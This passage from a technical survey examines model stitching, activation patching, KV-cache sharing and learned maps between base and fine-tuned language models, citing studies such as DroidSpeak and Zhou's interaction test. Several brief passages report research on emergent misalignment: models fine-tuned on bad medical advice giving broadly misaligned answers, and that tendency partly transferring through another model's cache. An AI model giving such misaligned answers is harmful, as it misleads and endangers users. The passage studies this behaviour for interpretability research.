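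Laubrock also compared the two checkpoints' activations using CKA. At the positions of the text the model had to judge, CKA was between 0.97 and 0.999 across layers. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The high values alone are weak evidence because CKA is biased upwards with only 238 texts, but the difference between the positions is informative.

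The models had to classify German textbook summaries, half written by humans and half by an AI, by who wrote them. The score is the sensitivity $d'$, calculated from how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other for each text. It is 0 for guessing and negative if the model ranks the texts in the wrong order. Neither fine-tuned model did the task well.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
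|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

In both models, the lower layers determined the result. Eight fine-tuned layers below 24 base layers were enough to remove Apertus's modest ability to tell the texts apart. Here again, the layers that matter most for a behaviour are not the ones whose activations drift most, which are usually the last ones.

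On a second set of texts, short chat messages, this pattern held in only one direction. The first 8 base layers of Apertus again restored roughly the base model's score, and the first 4 base layers of OLMo 2 removed most of the improvement that fine-tuning had brought on these texts. In the other direction, 8 fine-tuned layers under base layers were not enough to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning in either model, and 16 were needed.

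### Hybrids that behave like neither parent

Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 scored reliably outside the range between their parents' scores. One might expect every hybrid to fall within that range if stitching only combined two compatible halves. The largest deviation for Apertus was a hybrid that scored −0.50, which is 0.46 below the lower-scoring parent. The largest for OLMo 2 was 0.15. Another Apertus hybrid, with only the first fine-tuned layer under 31 base layers, scored 0.73, well above both parents. The −0.50 hybrid also put only 39% of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the fine-tuned one, so stitching had evidently disrupted its processing.

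To check whether stitching itself was the cause, Laubrock tested the same kinds of hybrids on a task that fine-tuning had hardly affected, judging whether statements about diverse facts were true. The parents scored 1.37 and 1.60 in Apertus and 1.78 and 1.74 in OLMo 2. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the parents' range, and none was outside it by more than 0.08. Stitching therefore doesn't damage the models' judgment in general.

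Laubrock calls this control incomplete. The models judged the factual statements accurately and confidently, but they scored close to chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder many texts. A fair comparison would need a task that the models do about equally badly and that fine-tuning has left unchanged, and nobody has run one. The chat messages help a little, because scores there were also low and no hybrid scored outside the parents' range.

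Scores outside the range would not prove that the coordinates differ, either. Fine-tuning adjusts all the layers together, so the upper layers may learn to compensate for a change in the lower ones. Replacing them with the base model's upper layers removes that compensation, so the change has its full effect on the score even if every direction has kept its meaning.

### Negated statements

The results for negated statements are much better evidence about the basis, because fine-tuning changed the answers so much. Before fine-tuning, Apertus ranked the true and false statements mostly in the wrong order, with a score of −0.87. Afterwards it scored 4.15, the highest score the method can give for 300 pairs of statements.

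| Layers taken from the other checkpoint | Fine-tuned layers below, base above | Base layers below, fine-tuned above |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.87 | 4.15 |
| First 8 | 1.21 | 4.15 |
| First 12 | 4.15 | 1.33 |
| First 16 | – | −0.94 |

With 12 fine-tuned layers below and 20 base layers above, the hybrid judged practically every pair correctly. Those 20 base layers had never done so on top of the base model's own lower layers. A random disturbance can shift a near-zero score, but it could hardly sort 300 pairs into the right order, so the base model's upper layers must have been able to use what the fine-tuned layers computed.

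The OLMo 2 results are consistent with this, though Laubrock gives fewer figures for that model. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.63 to 3.20. The improvement remained when base layers replaced the first 8 fine-tuned layers (3.76), but disappeared when they replaced the first 16 (0.38).

### Where in the prompt the difference lies

Stitching two checkpoints at some depth has the same effect as patching the whole residual stream at that depth for every token. Laubrock could therefore find which part of the prompt carried the difference by patching only some tokens. For the textbook summaries, the prompt contained an instruction, then the text, then the question and the word "Answer:" (in German).

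At layer 16, exchanging the activations after the text transferred essentially the whole difference between the base and fine-tuned models, while exchanging those of the text itself changed almost nothing. The base model's activations raised the fine-tuned Apertus's score from −0.04 to 0.41 and the fine-tuned OLMo 2's from −0.50 to 0.04. The fine-tuned models' activations lowered the base models' scores to −0.42 for Apertus and −0.61 for OLMo 2, somewhat below the fine-tuned models' own scores.

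The two checkpoints may still process the text differently. By layer 16, the later positions have already taken in information from the text through the recipient's own lower layers, and a patch at layer 16 can't undo that. When Laubrock repeated the exchange at 12 depths, the text activations carried part of the difference in Apertus, up to layer 12. The reliable effects were roughly a third to two thirds of the difference, depending on the layer and direction. In OLMo 2, the text activations had no effect at any depth.

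For the negated statements, the division was almost the reverse. At layer 12, patching only the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, though the base model's own weights computed everything else. By layer 20, that share had fallen to zero because the information had moved to the positions from which the model answers. In Apertus, the statement contributed at most 23%, while the positions after it contributed 96% as early as layer 10. Laubrock concludes that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, since the same thing happened when the question came second and the model couldn't know what to look for while reading the statement. The base model's upper layers could still use the new encoding, which is encouraging for cross-checkpoint patching.

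Such patches also worked in two versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. From about the middle of the network, patching the positions after the statement transferred between 97 and 100% of the improvement. These results are less certain, because the Gemma base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on "True" and "False". On the authorship task, the median CKA between Gemma's base and fine-tuned checkpoints at the answer position was only 0.20 to 0.31. The prompts were different, but a low CKA at the answer position is a poor reason to assume that patching will fail.

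### Layer swaps in the first steps of training

Laubrock's checkpoints came from finished, successful training runs. Wang and colleagues' speech models are a harder case because the hybrids used checkpoints from the first ten updates, when some models had temporarily lost much of their ability to recognise speech. The main results cover one learning rate per model, and an appendix adds the other two. For every checkpoint, Wang and colleagues joined the lower and upper layers at every possible depth (28 in Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM, 36 in MiMo-Audio).

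At the lowest learning rate, 0.00001, error rates generally varied smoothly with the depth at which the checkpoints were joined, especially in FireRed-LLM, the only model that showed no early failure at this rate. As the learning rate increased, the worst checkpoint of each run became less compatible with the pretrained layers. At 0.001, the mismatch extended across the network, and no particular group of layers consistently restored recognition. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from local, repairable damage to an almost complete loss of usable pretrained computation.

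This is the most direct evidence so far that a higher learning rate makes checkpoints less compatible, but it doesn't identify the cause. Ten updates of 0.001 can change a weight by about 0.01, or 64% of its typical size, which by the earlier estimate allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. At the lower rates, the updates were too small for a change of basis, but at this rate one is possible. The models trained at 0.001 also never recovered by themselves, though, and a hybrid that contains broken layers will fail in any basis. Fitting a rotation at the joint on separate recordings would help distinguish a change of basis from broken layers.

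### What copying keys and values tests

Researchers can also copy the attention heads' stored keys and values from one model to the other, instead of the residual stream. For each token, a head computes a key and a value from the stream, $k = W_K N(x)$ and $v = W_V N(x)$. When the model processes a later token, the head computes a query $q$, compares it with all the stored keys, and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. If one model writes the cache and another generates the answer from it, the second model must be able to use the first one's keys and values in every layer.

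Cache transfer and stitching have different requirements. If fine-tuning had rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix to match, the keys and values would be unchanged, so the cache would transfer perfectly even though every patch to the stream failed. Conversely, a rotation inside a head can ruin a cache transfer while leaving the stream unchanged. A successful cache transfer is therefore evidence about the coordinates inside the heads, and only indirectly about those of the stream.

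### Swapping caches between LoRA fine-tunes and their starting models

Loos and Eberle started from three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a LoRA correction for each of 12 tasks. They replaced the cache for the prompt without its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer as the model wrote it. They calculated each reported rate from at least 860 answers.

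Conventions such as answering in German mostly transferred to the starting model with the fine-tuned model's cache, though writing only in lower case reached only about 48% in Qwen2.5. Dispositions transferred less completely. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 7.2% of the time. The starting model never did so with its own cache, but did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer. Among the capabilities, extracting records in JSON format and parsing requests into labelled trees did not transfer, and writing Georgian and Hungarian words in phonetic script transferred only partly.

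Most of the effect came from very few tokens. As Loos and Eberle replaced more of the cache, the starting model's predictions changed abruptly at the system prompt and the template markers, which were the same in every training example. Replacing the cache for the user's words usually made little further difference. So when a convention transfers, it mainly shows that the starting model can use the fine-tuned model's keys and values at a few positions.

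In the other direction, the fine-tuned models generally lost their conventions but kept their capabilities when they worked from the starting model's cache. The main exceptions occurred when the starting model also supplied the cache for the answer. JSON extraction then got worse, and the models trained on labelled trees often repeated the same label or closing bracket endlessly. This repetition occurred in 17% of answers from Qwen2.5, 34% from Llama and 41% from Qwen3.5. Such loops were rare in nearly all other tests, and a language model rated a sample of the answers about as coherent as those of unpatched models.

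The loops may be a real case of incompatibility. To close the right brackets, a model has to keep track of what it has already written, and the fine-tuned model probably relies on its own encoding of the labels. The starting model had never learned the labels and may not have stored what was needed. In that case, the incompatibility would come from missing information rather than a change of coordinates.

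### Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning

The main experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001. In an appendix, Loos and Eberle varied the rate for the German task in Qwen2.5 and also trained versions without LoRA, changing all the weights. The table gives the share of answers in German when they replaced the cache for every prompt token except the last.

| Training | Learning rate | Starting model with fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with starting model's cache |
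|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | 78–97% | about 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 78–97% | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |
| Full | 0.00002 | 72% | 92% |
| Full | 0.00003 | 21% | 97% |

The range for LoRA covers all the learning rates tested. The higher the rate, the less the fine-tuned model depended on its own cache. Full fine-tuning followed the same curve as LoRA, but at about one eighth of the learning rate. This agrees with the common observation that LoRA needs a higher rate to learn as much. The rank of the LoRA correction mattered only at a higher rate. At 0.00005, 10 to 17% of answers stayed German for ranks up to 8, compared with 65% for rank 512.

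The fall to 21% in the last row matters most for patching. The fine-tuned model still answered in German at least 97% of the time, so either the starting model could not use the cache or the cache contained little that would make it answer in German. Loos and Eberle favour the second explanation, that heavy training moves the behaviour into the weights that generate the answer. The last column gives this some support, since the heavily trained model still produced German from a cache written by the starting model. But the test checked only the language, so an answer in fluent German that ignored the question would have passed. To show that the two models' keys and values are still compatible, the test would also need to check whether the answers were relevant to the prompt.

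Across six tasks in Qwen2.5 and Llama, full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 gave much the same results. When given the starting model's cache for the prompt, the fully trained models kept their conventions in 62 to 100% of answers, compared with 0 to 47% for LoRA at the same rate. Their caches still did not transfer JSON extraction at all.

### Sharing caches to save computation

Companies that run several fine-tuned versions of one model could save time by sharing caches between them. On one A100 graphics processor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes 4 seconds to process a 40,000-token prompt, while loading a finished cache takes 0.08 seconds. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a serving system in which one model reuses part of another's cache. They tested eight pairs of models that shared a common ancestor, though some pairs were two fine-tuned versions rather than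 a base model and its descendant. The model that received the cache was always the better of the two at the task.

When the receiving model reused the sending model's whole cache, it typically lost more than half its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. It still did better than the sending model alone. The sending model, which had processed the documents, was less capable, and that could explain much of the loss even if the two models' coordinates matched perfectly.

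Liu and colleagues then replaced the cache of one layer at a time. On average, only 11% of layers were critical, meaning that replacing their cache lowered the score by more than 10%. The critical layers differed between model pairs but hardly changed with the prompt.

Recomputing only the critical layers worked poorly because it can require several stitches. To compute a layer's keys and values, the receiving model needs the residual stream that enters that layer, but it hasn't run the layers below. DroidSpeak therefore takes the stream from the sending model, which is a direct stitch. In one pair, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. Recomputing only these required three stitches and produced a much larger output error than recomputing all of layers 16 to 27 after a single stitch, although the second method differs only in also recomputing the five non-critical layers in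 between.

Liu and colleagues attribute the extra error to differences between the two models' streams, which enter at every stitch and spread to the layers above. Each new stitch also discards whatever the receiving model had added to the stream since the last stitch. Some extra error would occur even if the two models used identical coordinates, so the experiment can't show how much of it comes from mismatched coordinates.

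By recomputing one continuous block of layers, DroidSpeak processed prompts 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as full recomputation, with negligible loss of quality. In one pair, recomputing 11 layers kept the score within 5% of the receiving model's own. *LRAgent* (2026), which reimplemented DroidSpeak for comparison, also recomputed about a third of the layers, 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12 of 36 in Ministral-8B. The recomputed share is roughly three times the share of critical layers, partly because the block has to include the layers between them. Small errors from many reused layers may also add up, which a test of one layer at a time would miss.

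These losses seem to conflict with Loos and Eberle's finding that capabilities mostly survive when a model uses another model's cache. But their models were only lightly fine-tuned, and their capability tasks used short inputs, whereas a HotpotQA answer depends on details scattered through long documents that the other model has processed. Loos and Eberle also cite a study in which ordinary LoRA adapters for question answering and mathematics lost only a few points with a shared base-model cache, which suggests that the amount of training separating two models matters at least as much as the task. In another study they cite, most instruction-tuned models became more harmful when they reused their base model's cache, and the cached values contributed more to this than the keys.

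## When is a learned map between the two streams needed?

In most of the experiments above that patched or stitched a base model and its fine-tuned version, researchers moved activations between the two models unchanged. For less closely related models, researchers usually first fit a map, a function that converts one model's activations into the other's coordinates. A base model and its fine-tuned version rarely seem to need one, and a flexible map can remove the difference that a patch is meant to reveal.

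### From no map to a trained layer

Suppose a researcher wants to copy activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model. As before, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the base and fine-tuned models' vectors for the same token. A map $T$ should turn each $y_i$ into something close to $x_i$, so the usual choice is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \|T(y_i) - x_i\|^2.$$

The result depends on which functions we allow for $T$. In the table, $\mu_{\text{base}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ft}}$ are the two models' average vectors, and the last column is for a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

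| Map | Form | What it can repair | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $h$ | nothing | 0 |
| Mean shift | $h + \mu_{\text{base}} - \mu_{\text{ft}}$ | a constant offset | 4,096 |
| Procrustes | $\mu_{\text{base}} + R(h - \mu_{\text{ft}})$ | an offset and a rotation or reflection | about 8.4 million |
| Affine | $Ah + c$ | also stretched or mixed directions, and a different width | about 16.8 million |
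| Trained stitching layer | usually $Ah + c$ | anything that improves the hybrid's answers | about 16.8 million |

The mean shift needs only the two averages, and the Procrustes map comes from the singular value decomposition described earlier. For the affine map, researchers often use ridge regression,

$$A = X_c^{\top}Y_c\,(Y_c^{\top}Y_c + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the centred base and fine-tuned vectors and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the entries of $A$ small.

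A stitching layer can be an affine map, but researchers train it to improve the hybrid model's answers, not to match activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) calls this approach "task loss matching" and fitting to the activations "direct matching".

In direct matching, a more flexible map can always fit the training text at least as well, so a low error on that text is weak evidence that the two streams are related. With 4,097 tokens or fewer, an affine map can usually fit a 4,096-dimensional stream perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) shows how badly flexible maps can generalise. Marincat trained several groups of four language-model cells, all built on one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, to pass numbers from one cell to the next as pairs of vectors. Marincat then fitted maps between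 groups using the vectors for nine numbers and tested them on eight others. When the groups had started from different initial weights, the receiving group followed the imported number 4% of the time without a map, 36% with a rotation, 20% with an affine map and 10% with a small neural network, compared with 6% for guessing. Nine numbers are very few for fitting a flexible map, but the order of the results is a good reason to try a rotation first.

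An affine map fitted by least squares can also weaken the features it transfers. If a feature has the same variance in both models but its values correlate at only 0.5, the map halves it, because that minimizes squared error. A rotation can't shrink anything, so it keeps the feature at full strength but leaves a larger error.

### Four combinations of early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested most directly whether a base model and its fine-tuned version need a learned map between them. The test used five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-32B) and their instruction-tuned versions. For each pair, Zhou split both models at about 60% of their depth and joined each one's early layers to its own late layers and to the other's, which gives two ordinary models and two hybrids.

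To choose what to measure, Zhou let both checkpoints continue the same prompt until their preferred next tokens differed. At that point, the score is the fine-tuned model's lead for its own choice,

$$Y(E, L) = \mathrm{logit}(t_{\text{ft}}) - \mathrm{logit}(t_{\text{base}}),$$

where $E$ is the checkpoint that supplies the early layers, $L$ is the one that supplies the late layers, and $t_{\text{ft}}$ and $t_{\text{base}}$ are the two preferred tokens. Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones changes the score by

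$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(\text{base}, \text{ft}) - Y(\text{base}, \text{base})$$

when the early layers are the base model's, and by

$$\Delta_{\text{ft}} = Y(\text{ft}, \text{ft}) - Y(\text{ft}, \text{base})$$

when they are the fine-tuned model's. The interaction is the difference, $C = \Delta_{\text{ft}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. If it is near zero, the late layers have the same effect whichever early layers come before them. If it is positive, they have more effect after their own.

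Over the five pairs, $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ averaged 0.76 and $\Delta_{\text{ft}}$ averaged 2.44, so the interaction averaged 1.68. It was positive in every pair. The fine-tuned late layers therefore lost about two thirds of their effect when given the base model's activations.

A mismatch of coordinates could produce this result. Rearranging the terms gives

$$C = \big[Y(\text{ft},\text{ft}) + Y(\text{base},\text{base})\big] - \big[Y(\text{base},\text{ft}) + Y(\text{ft},\text{base})\big].$$

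Only the last two terms involve hybrids, so only those terms are affected if one checkpoint can't use the other's activations. If a rotation caused this incompatibility, rotating the activations where the two checkpoints connect would fix the hybrids and change the interaction.

Zhou fitted a centred Procrustes map on half of each pair's prompts and measured the interaction on the other half. The interaction was 1.609 without the map and 1.615 with it, and it stayed positive in all five pairs. The late layers evidently depended on something in the output of their own model's early layers that a rotation couldn't reproduce.

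### Dependence without a mismatch

Seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B show how much this dependence can vary. Zhou measured all seven on the same 1,400 prompts, cutting each model at layer 19 of 32.

| Fine-tuned version | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, supervised training only | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 1.39 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
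| Tulu, after preference training | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.20 |

OpenMath2 is fine-tuned to solve math problems. On math prompts, its late layers raised the score by 3.43 when they received activations from the base model's early layers, and by 3.28 when they received activations from its own early layers. A large effect of fine-tuning can therefore carry over almost completely to the base model's activations.

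This kind of score might rise even if the late layers couldn't use the base model's activations, because they could simply lose the base model's initial preference for its own token. For the five instruction-tuned pairs, Zhou also counted how often the fine-tuned model's late layers made its token the first choice out of the whole vocabulary. This happened in 22% of cases when they followed the base model's early layers and 51% when they followed their own. The 22% figure would be unlikely if the late layers couldn't use the base model's activations. The same count for OpenMath2 would make the OpenMath2 result more secure.

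The three Tulu checkpoints are successive stages of one training process, and the interaction grew at each stage. A growing mismatch of coordinates might explain this, since further training usually moves the weights further. The Procrustes test didn't check this explanation, because it covered the five instruction-tuned pairs and not Tulu. But further training alone isn't enough to create an interaction. Zhou also continued the base model's training on computer code and on biomedical text. Both versions became better at predicting text in their field, yet their interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and 0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical version's interaction was 0.283, so some dependence may appear only on the material a model was trained on.

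Zhou's controlled experiment gives a clearer explanation. Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to answer short problems in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or with the answer reversed. The training data requested the format with an ordinary instruction in one version and with a meaningless code such as "DAX" in the other. Both versions used the same problems, answers, number of updates and LoRA settings, and the resulting weight changes were very nearly the same size. All the models produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

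Learning the codes raised the interaction by 5.56 in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama compared with learning from ordinary instructions, and the increase appeared in all six pairs of training runs. A base model's early layers already encode the meaning of "answer in JSON", so they can give the fine-tuned late layers information they can use. The base model hasn't been trained to connect "DAX" with JSON, so that connection isn't in the vector and no map can recover it.

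In Llama, the interaction was negative with ordinary instructions, between −3.8 and −6.2, and remained negative with codes in two of the three runs. Zhou also changed the comparison token after an initial analysis, because the two kinds of prompt had led to different choices. Without any comparison token, the codes still raised the corresponding interaction by 2.15 in Qwen and 4.13 in Llama. So the experiment is better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training than of any particular size of interaction.

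### What one rotation cannot exclude

Zhou's conclusion from the Procrustes test is suitably narrow, that one global rotation doesn't explain the interaction. Other kinds of mismatch could still contribute.

A least-squares fit mostly matches the directions with the largest variance. It could leave a mismatch uncorrected in a direction that varies little, or that matters in few of the 300 or so prompts used for each fit, even if the late layers depend strongly on that direction. The few coordinates with massive activations would make this worse.

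The map is also the same for every token. If fine-tuning had rearranged the activations only at certain positions, a single rotation would be a compromise between fitting those positions and fitting the others. Zhou gave both models the same raw prompts instead of each model's usual chat format, so the prompts probably lacked the template tokens, where chat-tuning seems to have some of its largest effects.

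A rotation can't correct stretched or sheared directions. An affine map could, but it would be harder to interpret because it might also reproduce what the model had learned. Even if the average didn't change, the fitted rotation could have improved the hybrids for some prompts and damaged those for others. Reporting how far the rotation was from the identity, and how much it reduced the error on new text, would make the test more informative. If the rotation was close to the identity, the two checkpoints already shared their main coordinates.

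The interaction doesn't seem to depend much on making the cut at 60% of the depth. Its average was positive at all seven depths tested, from 1.67 at 40% of the depth to 0.34 before the final block. Mismatched keys and values can't explain it either, because the late layers computed their own keys and values from the activations they received.

### Models that cannot exchange activations directly

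A map is unavoidable when the streams have different widths, since a vector of 512 numbers doesn't fit a model that expects 768. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained two maps together, $T_{\uparrow}$ from the small model to the large one and $T_{\downarrow}$ back again. For a token with vectors $a$ in the small model and $b$ in the large one, the loss was

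$$\|T_{\uparrow}(a) - b\|^2 + \|T_{\downarrow}(b) - a\|^2 + \alpha\big(\|T_{\downarrow}(T_{\uparrow}(a)) - a\|^2 + \|T_{\uparrow}(T_{\downarrow}(b)) - b\|^2\big),$$

apart from an averaging over coordinates. The terms with $\alpha$ encourage each map to undo the other. Chen and colleagues then joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other and measured the loss on web text.

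| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small below, large above | Large below, small above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models and limited by the weaker model of each pair. That description fits the GPT-2 hybrid with small lower layers, which did about as well as the small model alone, but the Gemma hybrid with small lower layers did much worse than either parent. Its loss was 0.92 above the large model's, so it typically gave the correct token about 40% of the probability that the large model did. By comparison, the losses of Laubrock's hybrids, which joined base and fine-tuned checkpoints without a map, differed from one another by at most 0.14.

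Part of the loss is inevitable because an affine map from 512 to 768 dimensions can vary its output in at most 512 directions. The output is therefore constant along at least 256 directions of the larger Pythia model's activation space, whatever the input. The small model may also not have computed some of the information that the large model's upper layers use.

Mapping the small Gemma model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.53, so the information survived the conversion. However, the large model's upper layers used the converted activations poorly. A map can therefore be almost perfectly reversible and still produce activations that the receiving model can't use well. Similarly, *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) warns that a converted state can closely resemble the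 receiving model's own without being usable in its place.

Individual directions can transfer better than whole states. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that affine maps could carry steering vectors from small models to large ones while largely preserving their effect. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, vectors that change the answer's language transferred from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter one almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others.

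Separately trained models need a map even when their widths match, because their streams can differ by an arbitrary rotation. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small models, each trained on only one language. They used translated sentences to fit rotations from the English model to five others, then applied these rotations to a different task. For instance, in a prompt asking for a country's capital, they replaced the German model's activation for that country with the English model's rotated activation for another. They counted the replacement as successful if the second country's capital became more likely.

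Patches within one model succeeded 76 to 98% of the time, depending on the language, and rotated patches from the English model succeeded 66 to 85% of the time. Random vectors succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance, and unrotated English activations did worse. An affine map had a smaller error than the rotation on new sentences (0.44 compared with 0.69), but it matched sentences to their translations less often and did worse in the patching test. In a real mismatch of coordinates like this one, direct patches do no better than random vectors, and a single rotation recovers most of the lost performance.

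Two models can have similar names but not be related in the required sense, because they were pretrained separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* matched coordinates between versions of one Qwen2.5 base model and paired at least 96% of them with their original partners. For separately pretrained pairs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5 to 3.1% of coordinates kept the same partner across sets of prompts.

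The same work shows that fitting a map can be worse than using none. In one experiment, it relabelled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B in a known way, fine-tuned the model in several runs, and tried to recover the correspondence between runs from their activations. After 1,500 steps, matching the final checkpoints recovered 60% of the coordinates, while the correspondence known from the start of training was still correct for all of them.

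Two fine-tuned versions of one base model can also sometimes exchange activations directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports material. It replaced the contributions of three attention heads in each model with those from another. All six transfers had a positive effect, with average scores from 0.59 to 1.19 on a scale where 0 means the replacement worked no better than the base model's heads and 1 means it worked as well as the model's own. The effects were small, though, and replacing three heads is a much easier test than replacing a whole stream. Such transfers also needn't always work, because new content learned from different random starting weights can end up in different directions even when the models share a frozen base, as in Marincat's groups.

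### How a map can add ability

A stitching layer trained on a task can perform well without making two models' activations alike. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this within single image classifiers. For each layer of a network, they looked for the layer whose output could best replace its own. The correct match is the layer itself. Direct matching, which fits the stitching layer to the target activations, always found the correct match. Task loss matching, which trains the stitching layer on the task, found it only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another.

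The stitching layers trained on the task started from the direct-matching solution, so training moved some of them away from a perfect match. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell a layer's ordinary activations from those the stitching layer produced. With task loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the two completely, even though the hybrids were accurate. The upper layers were evidently receiving unusual activations that still led to good answers.

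Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching a valid way to show that two models are incompatible. They reason that if even this forgiving method fails, nothing simpler will work. But training on the task alone can miss a good solution. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, to classify satellite images. At layer 2, a stitching layer trained only on the task reached 25% accuracy. The same kind of layer reached 49% when they fitted it to the activations where the models join, and 51% when they fitted it to the final activations of the model supplying the upper layers.

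With better training, some hybrids outperformed both original models. This could mean that the two models contain different information, or only that the stitching layer learned to classify satellite images. To find out, Mai and colleagues used a self-stitching baseline, which puts the same kind of trainable layer at the same depth between the lower and upper layers of a single model. The hybrids also outperformed these baselines, so the extra layer wasn't responsible for all the gain.

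A similar baseline would be useful when joining a base model to its fine-tuned version. Suppose a trained stitching layer connects the base model's lower layers to the fine-tuned model's upper layers, and the combined model reaches 80% accuracy. If the base model also reaches 80% with such a layer inserted, the result mostly reflects what the layer has learned. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests joining the upper layers to an untrained network, which gives another estimate of how much the layer can learn by itself.

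Self-stitching doesn't show whether the two models rely on the same information. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. The second did barely better than chance on ordinary images. But when the images contained the coloured pixels and the models were joined at deep layers, the first classifier's upper layers classified well using the output of the second's lower layers, so ordinary stitching made the two models look alike.

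Their alternative, invariance-aware stitching, tests whether the two models ignore the same details. For every training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the lower model's activations at the joint are nearly the same as for the original image. They then train the stitching layer on these artificial images, using the upper model's responses as the target. If both models ignore the same details, the upper model responds to the artificial images much as it does to the originals, and the stitching layer learns a useful map. If not, the hybrid does badly on real images. With the coloured-pixel classifier, the hybrid's agreement with the ordinary classifier soon fell to chance as the joint moved deeper. The method has been tried only on image classifiers, and text is harder to adjust in this way because it consists of separate tokens.

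### How a map can absorb the change

Direct matching avoids training on the task, but it can remove a change of content. Suppose the base model stores a feature with value $a$ as $(a, 0)$, and nothing uses the second coordinate. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the feature there too, at half strength, so its vector becomes $(a, 0.5a)$. The first coordinate keeps its meaning, and the second holds new content. A Procrustes fit finds a rotation of 27 degrees, which removes 94% of the squared difference and turns the fine-tuned vector into about $(1.12a, 0)$. If the researcher patches this vector into the base model, the new content is missing, and fine-tuning seems to have done little except make the old feature slightly stronger.

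The same confusion can arise with real activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave one model the same texts or images after two different instructions, such as to name the topic of a story or the emotion it expressed. They fitted maps from its activations under one instruction to those under the other, using almost the same range of maps as in the table above. The weights were identical, so the coordinates could not have changed between models. Yet a shift combined with a rotation and uniform scaling explained much of the difference on new examples, and affine maps nearly reproduced how those examples were arranged under the second instruction. A map that fits well is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning has changed the basis.

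In *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) use this effect deliberately. Their "task matrix" is a linear map from a middle layer of the base model to the last layer of the fine-tuned one. They fit it by least squares on the task's training examples and pass its output to the fine-tuned model's classifier. The table compares the task matrix with a linear probe on the base model, giving accuracy for RoBERTa-large on four of seven language tasks.

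| Task | Linear probe | Task matrix | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (HANS) | 81.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Airline queries (ATIS) | 89.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Banking queries (Banking77) | 64.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% |
| Emotions in tweets | 58.9% | 66.0% | 91.4% |

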